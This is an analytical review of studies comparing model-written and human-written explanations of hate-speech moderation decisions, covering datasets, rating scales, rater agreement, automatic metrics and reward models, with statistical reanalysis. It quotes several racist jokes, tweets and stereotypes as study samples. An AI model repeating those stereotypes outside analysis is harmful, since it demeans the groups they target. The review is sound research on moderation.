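# Model-written and human-written explanations of content-moderation decisions: clarity, informativeness and what clarity does not establish

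## What an explanation of a moderation decision is, and who writes it

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform keeps, hides or removes under its rules. For years, moderation software consisted mostly of classifiers, which give a post only a score or a label. Large language models such as ChatGPT can also explain in a sentence or two why a post breaks a rule, and moderation is moving towards them. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models treat reclaimed slurs, describes the retirement of Perspective API, a widely used scoring service, as marking that shift. In studies mostly from 2022 and 2023, and mostly about hate speech, researchers compared model-written explanations with human-written ones, and readers sometimes rated the model's text clearer.

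In one tweet, the writer asks whether people "consider identitarianism more of a viable future option than the alt right label" and remarks that Identity Evropa, an American white-nationalist group, seems to be heading that way. The human-written explanation on file for this tweet is "non-white people are enemies". *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023) reports three responses from the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which gave a different answer each time on whether the tweet was hateful. The first answer was that the case was unclear, because the tweet mentions a group known for white supremacist views but contains nothing hateful. The second was yes, because the tweet was "promoting the idea of a white-centric future". The third was no, because the writer was only asking for opinions on two ideologies.

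Each of the three ChatGPT answers would seem reasonable on its own. The human explanation is blunter, and a reader may struggle to find it in the tweet, which never mentions non-white people. The two also answered different questions, since ChatGPT gave reasons for a verdict and the human annotator spelled out a belief that the tweet supposedly conveys. Several comparisons of model and human explanations are based on pairs like this one.

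### Verdicts, highlights and free text

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, starts from an old formula, "someone explains something to someone". In moderation, what is explained is a verdict on whether a post breaks a rule, for example "hateful" or "not hateful".

Hate speech attacks or disparages people for characteristics such as race, religion or gender. Explicit hate speech does so openly, with slurs, threats or other direct expressions of hatred, while implicit hate speech relies on implication, stereotype or code. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) sorts implicit hate speech into six classes: white grievance, incitement, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and veiled threats. *ToxiREX* (2026) takes a cruder, two-part division from earlier research. Some people assert something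 harmful in plain words without using a toxic term, as in a demand that all non-white immigration end. Others write one thing and imply another, as in a tweet cited in *Latent Hatred* that expresses mock horror that Disney "will be forced into hiring Americans".

An explanation can be a highlight, which marks the words in the post that count toward the verdict without adding anything. It can also be a free-text explanation, which gives the reason in ordinary sentences and can include facts that the post does not contain. Research papers call this a natural language explanation. Wiegreffe and Marasović illustrate the difference with two sentences judged to contradict each other. In one, a dog runs on a track, and in the other, it runs around its yard. A highlight can mark "track" and "yard", but only a free-text explanation can add that people do not usually have a race track in their yard.

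Highlighting the relevant words explains a decision about explicit hate speech well enough, since a moderator who sees a marked slur rarely needs a paragraph about it. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark the words on which they based each verdict. They marked an average of about 5.5 of a post's 23 tokens (words or pieces of words). The three most common content words in the marked passages of hateful posts were two slurs and "moslems", a dated spelling of "Muslims". Those three words occur in 30% of the hateful posts.

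Highlighting words often fails to explain implicit cases, because no particular word carries the offence. ElSherief and colleagues studied 100 hateful tweets that their best classifier had missed, and in 19 of them the difficulty was how the parts of a sentence relate. In their example, "I like him and he's white", the insinuation depends on "and", but highlighting that word would not explain it. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, give the joke that dark humour is like a job because not everyone gets it, which relies on a stereotype about race and unemployment. They also point out that highlighting "ginger" does little to convey that the word can be a slur against redheads. Yet seven of the ten earlier datasets they list rely mainly on highlights.

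In two datasets that *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) covers, 6.1% and 1.8% of the toxic posts have no marked words, either because the annotators disagreed about which words to choose or because no specific words carried the toxicity. These shares probably understate how often toxicity is hard to tie to specific words, since people asked to highlight something will usually do so.

### Three readers

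The recipient of an explanation varies from case to case. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) is a survey that follows a post from detection through review to audit. It describes uses for explanations at each stage, and these uses are in tension with one another.

A moderator deciding a case faces many flagged posts and rules that keep changing. The moderator needs to be able to quickly check the passage at issue, the clause it may violate and any background the post takes for granted, such as the fact that the hashtag #WPWW stands for "white pride world wide". *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) describes detailed explanations as something for users or moderators "to consider and verify".

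A user whose post is removed needs to know which part of it broke which rule, in plain language and in enough detail to contest the decision. EU law now requires platforms to give reasons. Kath and colleagues treat the chance to understand and dispute a decision as a condition of its legitimacy. An implied statement, which is a short paraphrase of what an implicitly hateful post conveys, is a poor explanation for this user on its own. If a platform removed the Identity Evropa tweet and gave "non-white people are enemies" as the reason, the user would not learn which rule the tweet broke and would most likely reply that they never wrote that. ElSherief and colleagues imagined a gentler use, in which a platform shows people the implied meaning before they post so that they can reconsider.

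An auditor reviews many decisions together to check whether the system treats similar cases alike, whether it is harder on some groups than on others, and whether it follows the policy. An appeal body checks some of the same things in a single case. Both need to know what produced the verdict, as well as the arguments for it. A fluent reason that played no part in the verdict could still help a moderator think and give a user something to dispute, but it would mislead an auditor.

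### Where the human texts come from

The annotators for the three datasets that matter most here were mostly crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. None of the datasets contains explanations that a platform's moderators wrote on the job. The researchers' instructions largely fixed what the crowd workers could write.

Sap and colleagues built the Social Bias Inference Corpus from 44,671 posts on Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. Three workers in the United States or Canada, from a pool that was 82% White, judged each post. They first said whether it could offend anyone, which is a much lower bar than whether it breaks a platform's rules. Workers who thought it might, and who saw a group as its target, then named the group and wrote two to four stereotypes that the post referred to or implied. The instructions asked for simple phrases and forbade copying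 from the post. For the remark that "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", the implied statement is that women are less qualified, which is about as good an explanation as this format allows. Other entries are less closely tied to the post. For a joke in which a teacher calls a Black pupil a disgrace to his race for missing the bin with a paper ball, the human answers range from "are good at basketball" to "do not take things seriously".

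The tweet about Identity Evropa comes from the Latent Hatred corpus. ElSherief and colleagues collected tweets from the accounts of American hate groups between 2015 and 2017 and filtered out those with obvious slurs. Three crowd workers sorted each remaining tweet into explicit hate, implicit hate or neither, and all three agreed on 45.6% of them. Research assistants then reviewed the 4,909 tweets that a majority had labelled implicit hate and removed those they judged not hateful, which left 4,153. Later additions brought the corpus to 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets according to ElSherief and colleagues, or 6,358 according to Huang and colleagues.

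Two annotators wrote down the target group and the implied statement for each of these tweets. They were told at the top of their task sheet that an earlier stage had already classed the tweet as implicit hate speech. They had to write the implied statement in the form "GROUP are" or "GROUP do", again without copying. They were not asked whether they agreed with the classification or why the tweet broke a rule. "Non-white people are enemies" is the kind of answer these instructions invite. Later researchers used it as a "human-written explanation", so any comparison in which the human text looks terse or abrupt has to allow for the instructions the annotators were given.

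The explanations in HateXplain are words highlighted in the posts, not written sentences. Mathew and colleagues collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a network popular with the far right, by searching for words from lists of offensive terms. They tried out 621 workers and kept 253. Three of these workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and on 919 posts all three chose different labels. Where the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three annotators highlighted the words that could justify that label. Mathew and colleagues tried to have the same annotators label and highlight each post but could not always do so, so some highlights are one person's guess at another person's reasons.

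The labels are also open to question. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two specialists reviewed the 597 of 1,922 test posts on which a new classifier disagreed with the HateXplain label, and judged 335 of those labels problematic. They reviewed only disagreements, so the result doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset, but it is a reason not to assume that the human label is correct.

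### Three ways to get a reason out of a model

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so it matters whether a prompt asks for the verdict or the reason first.

Huang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a tweet, asked for a yes or no on whether it was implicitly hateful, and ended the prompt with "Explain why in one sentence". The explanation could not have shaped the verdict it followed. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) also asked for the explanation after the decision. A model that reads text and images decided a case under a written policy, and a further turn asked it for two or three sentences of explanation. The model had to name the element of the post that triggered the decision, state the rule and quote the policy word for word. It was also told to leave out its reasoning and any alternatives it had considered, and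 to "State only the justification for your final conclusion". Such an explanation suits a user who wants a short answer, but it leaves out much of what an auditor would ask for.

Chain-of-thought prompting reverses the order, so the model writes its reasoning before its verdict. Kath and colleagues give the example "He's one of those people". The model first writes that "those people" refers to a minority group and implies that its members are undesirable, and only then concludes that the post is hate speech. Reasoning written first can influence the verdict, though it may not do so in a given case. Many recent models also write out hidden reasoning before they answer, so a reason that appears after the verdict may draw on earlier reasoning that the reader never sees.

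In both arrangements the model explains its own verdict, whereas in a label-supplied explanation someone gives it the verdict to explain. In *Chain of Explanation*, Huang, Kwak and An (2023) trained small language models to complete a prompt that contained the tweet, the question "Is the text hateful?" with the answer "Yes" already filled in, the name of the target group and the opening words "It is hateful because:". They scored the results by how many words they shared with the implied statements in Latent Hatred. For their best model, removing the target group from the prompt cut the score from 61.8 to 45.5, while removing the "Yes" left it almost unchanged at 61.9. This is to be expected, since every tweet in the set was hateful and the "Yes" added no information.

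By this definition, the Latent Hatred annotators also wrote label-supplied explanations, because they were given the verdict and wrote the rest. In the study that compared ChatGPT's explanations with theirs, ChatGPT had to reach its own verdict first, so it and the annotators did different tasks.

The information supplied to a model can also make it unclear who wrote an explanation. Vecchi and colleagues had four models explain each of 30,899 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus in three rounds. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, the prompt also stated whether people considered the post offensive. The third added the target group and the stereotype that human annotators had written down, so the most informed "model-written" explanations were based partly on a human explanation. The same happens in training data. Kath and colleagues describe HateCOT, a set of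 some 52,000 explained examples, as a resource for teaching models to reason toward a verdict. According to Vecchi and colleagues, its makers generated the explanations by giving a model the existing labels, targets and highlights, so the model already had the verdict when it wrote the reasoning.

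## What clarity and informativeness mean and how they are rated

Researchers who compare explanations usually show readers a post and an explanation of it, then have them score the explanation on a numbered scale. The comparison of ChatGPT with human annotators used two such scales, clarity and informativeness. Researchers have used "informativeness" in two quite different senses, and even readers given the same definition often disagree about the same text.

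### The wording of the scales

In *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, Huang and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate explanations from 1 to 7 for clarity and informativeness. Their wording resembles that of *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021), which asked readers "How clear the meaning of an explanation is" and "How relevant the information of an explanation is". Those explanations described Bayesian networks, diagrams of how some events make others more or less likely.

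Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, surveyed 2,400 people about explanations written by GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The survey used four quality scales from 1 to 5, none of which was for clarity.

| Scale | Study | What raters scored |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, 1–7 | Huang and colleagues | How clear the explanation is, from "Completely Unclear" to "Very Clear" |
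| Informativeness, 1–7 | Huang and colleagues | Its relevance "in explaining why a tweet would be considered hateful", from "Completely Not Informative" to "Very Informative" |
| Informativeness, 1–5 | Wang and colleagues | Whether it "provides new information, such as explaining the background and additional context" |
| Fluency, 1–5 | Wang and colleagues | Whether it "follows proper grammar and structural rules" |
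| Soundness, 1–5 | Wang and colleagues | Whether it "seems valid and logical" |
| Persuasiveness, 1–5 | Wang and colleagues | Whether it "seems convincing" |

The two definitions of informativeness can give opposite results for an explanation that repeats the post. For a tweet in the Latent Hatred corpus that begins "illegal immigrants are not americans", a small model that Huang and colleagues trained for *Chain of Explanation* generated the explanation "Immigrants are not Americans". A rater scoring relevance could reasonably give that a 5 because it identifies the offending claim, while a rater scoring new information should give it the lowest mark. Informativeness scores from the two studies therefore can't be compared, even after converting between the 5-point and 7-point scales.

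In a later study of fact-checking, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 12 participants ranked explanations separately by how well they help the reader check the claim, cover everything that matters, and avoid irrelevant or repeated material. A single informativeness score can mix these three qualities.

A text can also be clear but contain little information. In one joke in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, someone paints a computer black hoping it will run faster, and then it doesn't work. A model-written explanation included the two stereotypes behind the joke, that Black people are fast and that they do not work. Vecchi and colleagues rewrote this explanation by hand to include only "a metaphor that can invoke racial stereotypes" and a risk of reinforcing harmful biases. The rewritten version is easy to follow, but a reader who missed the point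 of the joke still wouldn't know which stereotypes it relies on. It therefore deserves a good mark for clarity and a poor one for informativeness.

The clarity scale is also ambiguous. "Non-white people are enemies", the human explanation of the Identity Evropa tweet, is short, plainly worded and hard to misread, so a rater who finds it unclear is probably judging whether it follows from the tweet. In *Rule2Text* (2025), a study of explanations for rules in databases, clarity covers both how easily a reader can understand the explanation and "how naturally it reads". On that definition, a stilted sentence loses marks for clarity even if its meaning is obvious. The human baseline could lose marks this way because the annotators had to write in a clipped "GROUP are" format.

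### Fluency, soundness and persuasiveness

Fluency is the narrowest of these qualities, since an explanation can be grammatical and still vague or wrong. Soundness depends on whether the reasons are consistent with each other and support the verdict. Persuasiveness is how well the explanation convinces the reader, which it can do even when its reasoning is bad.

One tweet in the survey by Wang and colleagues suggests banning Nazis before worrying about what the writer tweets. They told GPT-3 to explain why the tweet was hateful, and GPT-3 wrote that it "downplays the severity of Nazi ideology", which is nearly the opposite of what it does. Three raters gave this explanation average scores of 4.0 for fluency, 3.0 for informativeness, 2.7 for soundness and 2.0 for persuasiveness. The raters evidently recognized that the explanation was well written but poorly argued.

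Raters don't always separate the scales this well. In the same survey, GPT-3's explanations averaged 3.85 for fluency when it was asked why a hateful tweet was hateful, but 3.04 when it had to argue that such tweets were not hateful. Raters probably marked down explanations they disliked on every scale, since the grammar is unlikely to have been that much worse. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated fluency separately from how well the explanation captured why the text was hate speech. Explanations of mistaken verdicts scored lower on the second scale, while their fluency could remain acceptable. Raters therefore seem able to separate the two, but it isn't safe to assume they have without looking at the scores.

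### How far raters agree

Most of these studies measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement).

Observed disagreement is the average difference between scores that raters gave to the same explanation. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two scores in the whole set. For numbered scales, researchers often square the differences, so a 4-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a 1-point gap. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that raters agree no more than they would by chance.

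Suppose three raters give one explanation 6, 6 and 5 and another 2, 3 and 2. The average squared difference between scores is 0.67 within each explanation and 7.2 across all six scores, so alpha is 0.91. Now suppose the second explanation gets 5, 6 and 6 instead. The raters agree as closely as before, but alpha drops to −0.25 because the two explanations' scores hardly differ. A low alpha can therefore mean that raters are careless, that they understand the scale differently, or that the explanations are about equally good.

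Raters often disagreed in *Chain of Explanation* (Huang et al., 2022). Mechanical Turk workers who rated explanations of implicit hate speech reached an alpha of only 0.14. Huang and colleagues then hired three experienced research assistants to rate 100 explanations, and removed those on which the raters could not reach a consensus. The remaining 68 had an alpha of 0.35.

The rule for removing explanations came from Clinciu and colleagues. They counted a score of 5 or more as good and anything lower as bad, and dropped an explanation if the numbers of good and bad scores differed by one or less. With three raters, a 2–1 split differs by one, so an explanation stays only if all three scores are good or all three are bad. The 0.35 therefore measures agreement only on the explanations left after the most disputed ones, almost a third of the total, were removed. Clinciu and colleagues got similar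 figures after their own filtering, 0.32 for clarity and 0.38 for informativeness, and describe values between 0.21 and 0.40 as "fair".

Alpha describes single ratings, whereas studies report means, and means are more reliable. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, show how large the gain can be. They had 13 people rate the similarity of each of 353 pairs of words, and then repeated the exercise. The reliability of a single rating was 0.57, while that of the 13-person mean was 0.94. If r is the reliability of one rating, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the mean of k ratings:

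k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With three raters, the research assistants' 0.35 becomes about 0.62, and the crowd workers' 0.14 becomes about 0.33. These figures are rough because the formula strictly applies to a related measure, intraclass correlation. They suggest that the research assistants' mean rating is a fair indication of how one explanation compares with another, and that the crowd workers' mean gives very little indication.

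The mean score over a set of explanations can be useful even if the score of each individual text is unreliable. Random errors largely cancel out over 100 explanations, so a clear gap between the means for model-written and human-written texts can be real. Random noise is more likely to hide such a gap than to create one.

Averaging ratings does not remove a preference that raters share. If most of them think longer or smoother sentences are clearer, that preference will shift the mean however many people take part, and it may even raise alpha. A good average also does not show that an explanation is clear to most readers. Clinciu and colleagues found explanations that one person rated highly for clarity and another considered very unclear, and a platform sending such an explanation to a user can't know whether that user will find it clear.

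In the comparison of ChatGPT with human annotators, Huang and colleagues collected three ratings per explanation, then had research assistants review the ratings and settle disagreements. They report no agreement figure, so it is hard to know how much the final scores reflect the crowd rather than the assistants. They also collected ratings of the human and ChatGPT texts in separate experiments, so no rater had to choose between the two.

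Training raters can raise their agreement considerably. Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, began with Mechanical Turk workers and got an alpha of 0.139. They then trained graduate students on examples of low, moderate and high quality, and hired only those who got at least nine out of ten answers right in a test. These raters reached an alpha of 0.68 on explanations from Latent Hatred, using the same two seven-point scales. But they had learned the researchers' idea of a clear explanation, so their scores, though more consistent than the crowd workers', are weaker evidence of what an ordinary user would find clear.

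### Automatic scores

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers compute a score instead. The older methods count the words an explanation shares with a human-written reference text. BLEU-1, for example, is roughly the proportion of the explanation's words that also occur in the reference. BLEURT is a language model trained to estimate how well one text matches another in meaning.

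In *Chain of Explanation*, Huang and colleagues checked whether such scores ranked explanations in the same order as their human raters. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Automatic score | Correlation with clarity | Correlation with informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (shared words) | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| ROUGE-L (shared words in the same order) | 0.18 | 0.32 |
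| BERTScore (similarity of word meanings) | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| BLEURT (learned metric) | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The two word-overlap scores are barely correlated with clarity, and in a sample of this size the correlations are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Word overlap can miss shared meaning. For example, the human reference for the tweet about illegal immigrants is "Illegal immigrants should get deported". The explanation "The writer wants undocumented people expelled" means nearly the same thing but would score zero on BLEU-1 because it shares no words with the reference. Huang and colleagues got a large gain in BLEU-1 by naming the target group in the prompt, which mainly shows that the output's wording became more like the annotators'.

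BLEURT does better, but its correlation of 0.41 still leaves most of the variation in clarity unexplained. It also measures closeness to the implied statement, so an explanation that improved on the annotator's terse sentence could score lower for being different.

*HateXScore* (2026) presents four automatic scores made for explanations of hate speech. Its human evaluation used three raters with moderation experience and 600 explanations by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For two of the scores, the evaluation counted the automatic score as an additional rater and calculated how well it agreed with the human raters.

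### ChatGPT as a rater

Researchers can also save effort by asking a language model to rate the explanations. In the 2024 study, Huang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the definitions of clarity and informativeness, with examples of high and low scores, and asked it to rate 300 human-written explanations. A third came from Latent Hatred, and the others explained logical inferences and verdicts on political claims. They used the May 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo, which is now long out of date, and judged its ratings against those of the trained graduate students.

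ChatGPT's scores rose and fell with the human ones in all three of the study's sets, though the correlation was weaker for hate speech than for the other two. When the task was only to sort the hate-speech explanations into high and low quality, ChatGPT's F1 scores were 0.97 for informativeness and 0.95 for clarity, where 1 is perfect. Answering "high" every time would have scored 0.96 on both, because nearly all the explanations were in the high group.

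With three levels of quality, ChatGPT beat such a constant guess by 0.13 for informativeness and 0.10 for clarity. On the full seven-point scale, its F1 fell to 0.58 for informativeness and 0.46 for clarity. It gave the exact score more often than a constant guess, but its typical error was slightly larger, at 0.86 points compared with 0.80 for informativeness and 0.95 compared with 0.86 for clarity.

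Huang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT which of two explanations was better. Across the three sets, ChatGPT was about 3 percentage points better than human raters at picking the clearer text and nearly 5 points worse at picking the more informative one. For informativeness in the hate-speech set, its F1 was below 0.40 even when the two explanations were three points apart on the scale. A rater can often judge clarity from the explanation alone, but judging whether a reason bears on a hateful tweet requires understanding the tweet.

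When ChatGPT was asked three times about the same text, its answers had an alpha of 0.74, slightly above the 0.72 among the human raters. The two figures are not comparable, because the first measures the consistency of a single model and the second measures agreement between different people. Since every explanation in the test was human-written, the study also does not show whether ChatGPT would favour text written by a model.

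### The HARM study

The *HARM* study by Vecchi and colleagues tested several newer automatic raters, mainly reward models. A reward model is trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers use its scores to train chatbots and, increasingly, to judge texts. Vecchi and colleagues suspected that reward models trained for safety would give lower scores to any explanation that mentions a stereotype, even though explaining a hateful post often requires naming one.

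Vecchi and colleagues used the 370,788 explanations that four models wrote at three levels of human context. The models were given only the post at level 1, the post and the human verdict at level 2, and the target group and stereotype as well at level 3. They expected the explanations to improve with each level.

To check this, they took 200 items, each a post with its three explanations, and asked Mechanical Turk workers to rank the explanations from 1 (best) to 3. The mean ranks were 2.18 for level 1, 1.99 for level 2 and 1.82 for level 3, where random ranking would give 2.00 for each. The differences are in the predicted order and statistically significant, but small. Raters preferred level 3 to level 1 in 61% of cases, and put all three in the predicted order in 23%, compared with about 17% expected by chance. For offensive posts, knowing the verdict made no difference by itself, since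 raters preferred level 2 to level 1 only 48% of the time.

The ratings were noisy too. Vecchi and colleagues collected 600 rankings and kept 343 after removing those with tied ranks and those from workers who showed several signs of carelessness, such as answering too quickly to have read the text. The remaining rankings came from 26 people and averaged fewer than two per item.

The workers ranked explanations by "explanatory fidelity". The instructions defined a faithful explanation as one that "accurately points out the offensive content", such as a stereotype or slur, and clearly explains why it is offensive. This is fidelity to the post, not to what led the model to its verdict. At levels 2 and 3, the prompt supplied the verdict, so the model had none of its own to explain.

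The definition also favours level 3, because raters were told to value explanations that point out the stereotype, and only at level 3 did the model receive the stereotype from a human annotator. Stating that stereotype faithfully is not the same as being clear, and by a standard readability formula, the level 3 explanations were slightly harder to read than those at level 1.

Vecchi and colleagues then scored the explanations with two general reward models, ArmoRM and URM, and counted how often the explanation with more human context got the higher score. The table lists these figures with the human preferences and the results of HARM, the reward model they built.

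| Preference | People | ArmoRM | URM | HARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 over level 1 | 56% | 62% | 58% | 73% |
| Level 3 over level 1 | 61% | 49% | 44% | 87% |
| Level 3 over level 2 (offensive posts) | 59% | 28% | 23% | 79% |

The general reward models agreed with people on the first comparison but disagreed on the last, where the explanations differed only in whether the model writing them had been given the target and the stereotype. The four models that had written the explanations also scored them from 1 to 5. They scored the level with more context higher in only 11% to 19% of cases. Vecchi and colleagues counted every tie as an error, and a five-point scale produces many ties, so the low rate doesn't mean the models preferred the opposite order.

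More direct evidence comes from explanations that Vecchi and colleagues sanitized by hand, removing references to stereotypes, as in the explanation of the computer joke. ArmoRM scored the sanitized versions 37% higher on average. The percentage means little because the scores are close to zero. For the computer joke, the score rose from 0.0015 to 0.0295, an increase of well over 1,000%. Some of the rewritten texts were also much shorter and more hedged than the originals, and either change could have raised the scores. Still, the increase fits the other results, in which ArmoRM's scores tended to be higher for explanations that another classifier considered inoffensive and lower for those with negative sentiment. A developer who used such a model to select explanations would tend to get vague ones that don't make clear what was wrong with the post.

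HARM is meant to correct this. It learns new weights for 19 ArmoRM scores, which cover qualities such as coherence, complexity and safety, with one set of weights for offensive posts and another for inoffensive ones. Its high figures in the table should be read with caution because Vecchi and colleagues both trained and tested it on the assumption that more context makes a better explanation. Its rankings match that assumed order much more often than people's do. On comments from a different dataset, HARM scored level 2 above level 1 in 66% of cases, against 53% for ArmoRM, but this test also used the assumed order rather than human ratings as its standard.

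One printed example shows both kinds of failure. The post is a racist joke that paracetamol tablets are white "because they work". The level 1 explanation missed the point and called the joke light humour, yet ArmoRM scored it highest. HARM gave its highest score to the level 2 explanation, which recognised that the joke was about race but wrongly claimed that it implies people of African descent are white. The level 3 explanation correctly stated that the joke implies Black people don't work.

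## How model explanations have scored against human-written ones

Huang and colleagues made the two comparisons that bear most directly on hate speech, testing a small model in 2022 and ChatGPT in 2023 against the human-written implied statements from Latent Hatred. The human explanations scored higher on informativeness in 2022, and ChatGPT's scored higher on clarity in 2023.

### A small model in 2022

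BART was the best of the five small models that Huang and colleagues trained for *Chain of Explanation*. The table gives the research assistants' mean scores for BART's explanations and for the annotators' own texts, excluding disputed cases.

| | Human-written | BART | Human lead (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 5.20 | 4.48 | 0.72 (0.1 to 1.3) |
| Clarity | 4.53 | 4.34 | 0.19 (−0.3 to 0.6) |

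The intervals in the last column are calculated from the ones Huang and colleagues give for each mean, assuming the two sets of ratings are independent. They describe BART as "slightly" behind the annotators on both scales. The annotators' lead on informativeness is probably real, and "slightly" understates it, but the clarity ratings don't show who was ahead.

This comparison was fair in one respect, because BART had learned to write in the same clipped style as the annotators. For the tweet about illegal immigrants, the annotator wrote that they "should get deported", while BART wrote "Immigrants are taking over society". Both are short and easy to read, but the tweet contains no claim that immigrants are taking over. A rater would mark BART down for relevance rather than clarity, and the larger gap was on informativeness. BART also had some help, since its prompt named the target group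 that a human annotator had identified.

### ChatGPT in 2023

The following year, Huang and colleagues drew 100 tweets at random and picked one of ChatGPT's three answers to each. Mechanical Turk workers rated these answers and separately rated the implied statements for the same tweets.

ChatGPT's mean score for clarity was 5.39, against 4.68 for the human texts, with t(197) = −3.73 and p < 0.001. The t value is the gap between the means divided by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from sample to sample. The minus sign only reflects the order of subtraction. The published numbers are enough to work out how large and how certain the gap is:

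- standard error = 0.71 ÷ 3.73 ≈ 0.19
- 95% interval = 0.71 ± 1.97 × 0.19, or about 0.3 to 1.1 points
- standard deviation of the scores = 0.19 ÷ √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 1.35
- gap in standard deviations = 0.71 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.53

ChatGPT's explanations scored on average about 0.7 points higher than the human-written ones on a seven-point scale, or roughly half a standard deviation. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen ChatGPT explanation would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

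The interval allows for chance differences between texts, but not for differences between the two groups of workers, who may have had different rating habits. A few people often complete much of the work on Mechanical Turk, so a handful of generous raters in one experiment could raise a whole set of scores. Huang and colleagues also analysed the two sets of texts as if they were unrelated, although each tweet had one text from each set. Comparing the texts tweet by tweet might have given a more precise estimate.

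The difference in informativeness between ChatGPT's explanations and the human-written ones was not statistically significant (t(198) = −0.69, p = 0.49). A gap at least this large would turn up by chance about half the time if the two were equally informative, but the result doesn't show that they were. Huang and colleagues show the means only in a graph, but if the scores varied about as much as those for clarity, ChatGPT was ahead by 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes a slight lead for the human texts and a half-point lead for ChatGPT, which would be more than two-thirds the size of its lead on clarity. If ChatGPT's true lead had been 0.3 points, a study of this size would have detected it only about one time in three.

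To show that two kinds of text are equally informative, researchers must decide beforehand the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then check that the plausible range for the difference lies within that margin. Under the same assumption about the spread of scores, these data would narrowly pass such a test with a margin of 0.5 points and fail it with a margin of 0.3. Huang and colleagues set no margin. Their study shows that readers found ChatGPT's explanations clearer, but not that they found them more informative.

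Another problem with the informativeness scores is that ChatGPT did not always agree that the tweets were hateful. Across the full set of 795 tweets, its three answers combined were "not hateful" for 146 and "uncertain" for 13. If the sample of 100 was similar, about 20 of the rated texts did not argue that the tweet was hateful, and most of those argued that it wasn't. Yet raters scored each text on how relevant it was in explaining why the tweet *would* be considered hateful. If those 20 texts scored a point lower than the rest, they lowered ChatGPT's mean by 0.2 points, more than the whole estimated gap. Separate means for the two groups would show whether ChatGPT was more informative when it judged the tweet hateful.

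### Differences besides the writer

The human explanation of the Identity Evropa tweet, "non-white people are enemies", has four words. ChatGPT's three answers about the same tweet have 21 to 39 words, not counting the opening "Yes", "No" or "It's unclear". The annotators had to fill in a "GROUP are" template for a dataset, while ChatGPT was prompted to explain its answer in a sentence. The gap in clarity could therefore come from the texts' length or format, the writers' skill or their instructions.

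Readers tend to rate longer explanations higher. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), which is about explanations of automated recommendations, the rank correlation between word count and human ratings was 0.46. Texts that a standard formula scores as harder to read also tended to get higher ratings. This doesn't prove that length itself raised the ratings, since longer texts may also say more. If length were the main reason for ChatGPT's lead in clarity, one would expect its lead in informativeness to be at least as large, because more words can carry more content. Huang and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's clarity to its "more comprehensive illustrations", but comprehensiveness should have raised the informativeness scores too. It may have, but the texts that denied the tweet was hateful could have hidden the effect.

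Format seems a more likely explanation for clarity. One of ChatGPT's answers begins with the post's subject, a white supremacist group, so the reader knows which part of the tweet matters before learning why. With the annotator's implied statement, the reader has to find the connection. An editor could turn it into "The post recommends a white-nationalist group as the way forward, and such groups treat non-white people as enemies". Most readers would probably find that version clearer, though it has the same idea and shows no deeper understanding of the tweet.

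There is one reason to doubt this. Clinciu and colleagues' raters gave human-written explanations of Bayesian networks a mean clarity of 4.65, almost the same as the implied statements got in 2022 and 2023, although the writers of those explanations did not have to fill in a "GROUP are" template. Perhaps the clipped format lowers clarity scores less than it seems to, or perhaps a diagram of probabilities is harder to explain than a tweet.

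These studies provide little evidence of how well the annotators could explain a moderation decision, because the annotators never had a chance to show it. In the 2022 comparison, where human and model explanations had the same format, the annotators' explanations scored higher on informativeness and about the same on clarity, but the model was far weaker than ChatGPT.

The annotators' instructions may matter as much as the format, because raters judged the implied statements as answers to a question the annotators had not been asked.

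A fair comparison would give people and the model the same posts, rule, question and word limits. It would either tell both the verdict or let both decide. The human explanations should come from several people who might do this work on a platform, such as trained moderators, so that the result doesn't depend on one person's style. Raters should see both explanations of a post in random order without knowing who wrote which.

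Researchers could separate the effect of format from that of the writer by having a person and a model each write a fragment and a full sentence for every post. If full sentences score higher than fragments by the same amount for both writers, and the human and model sentences score alike, then ChatGPT's lead in 2023 came from the format. If the model's sentences score higher than the person's, the model explains more clearly.

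### Sexist videos

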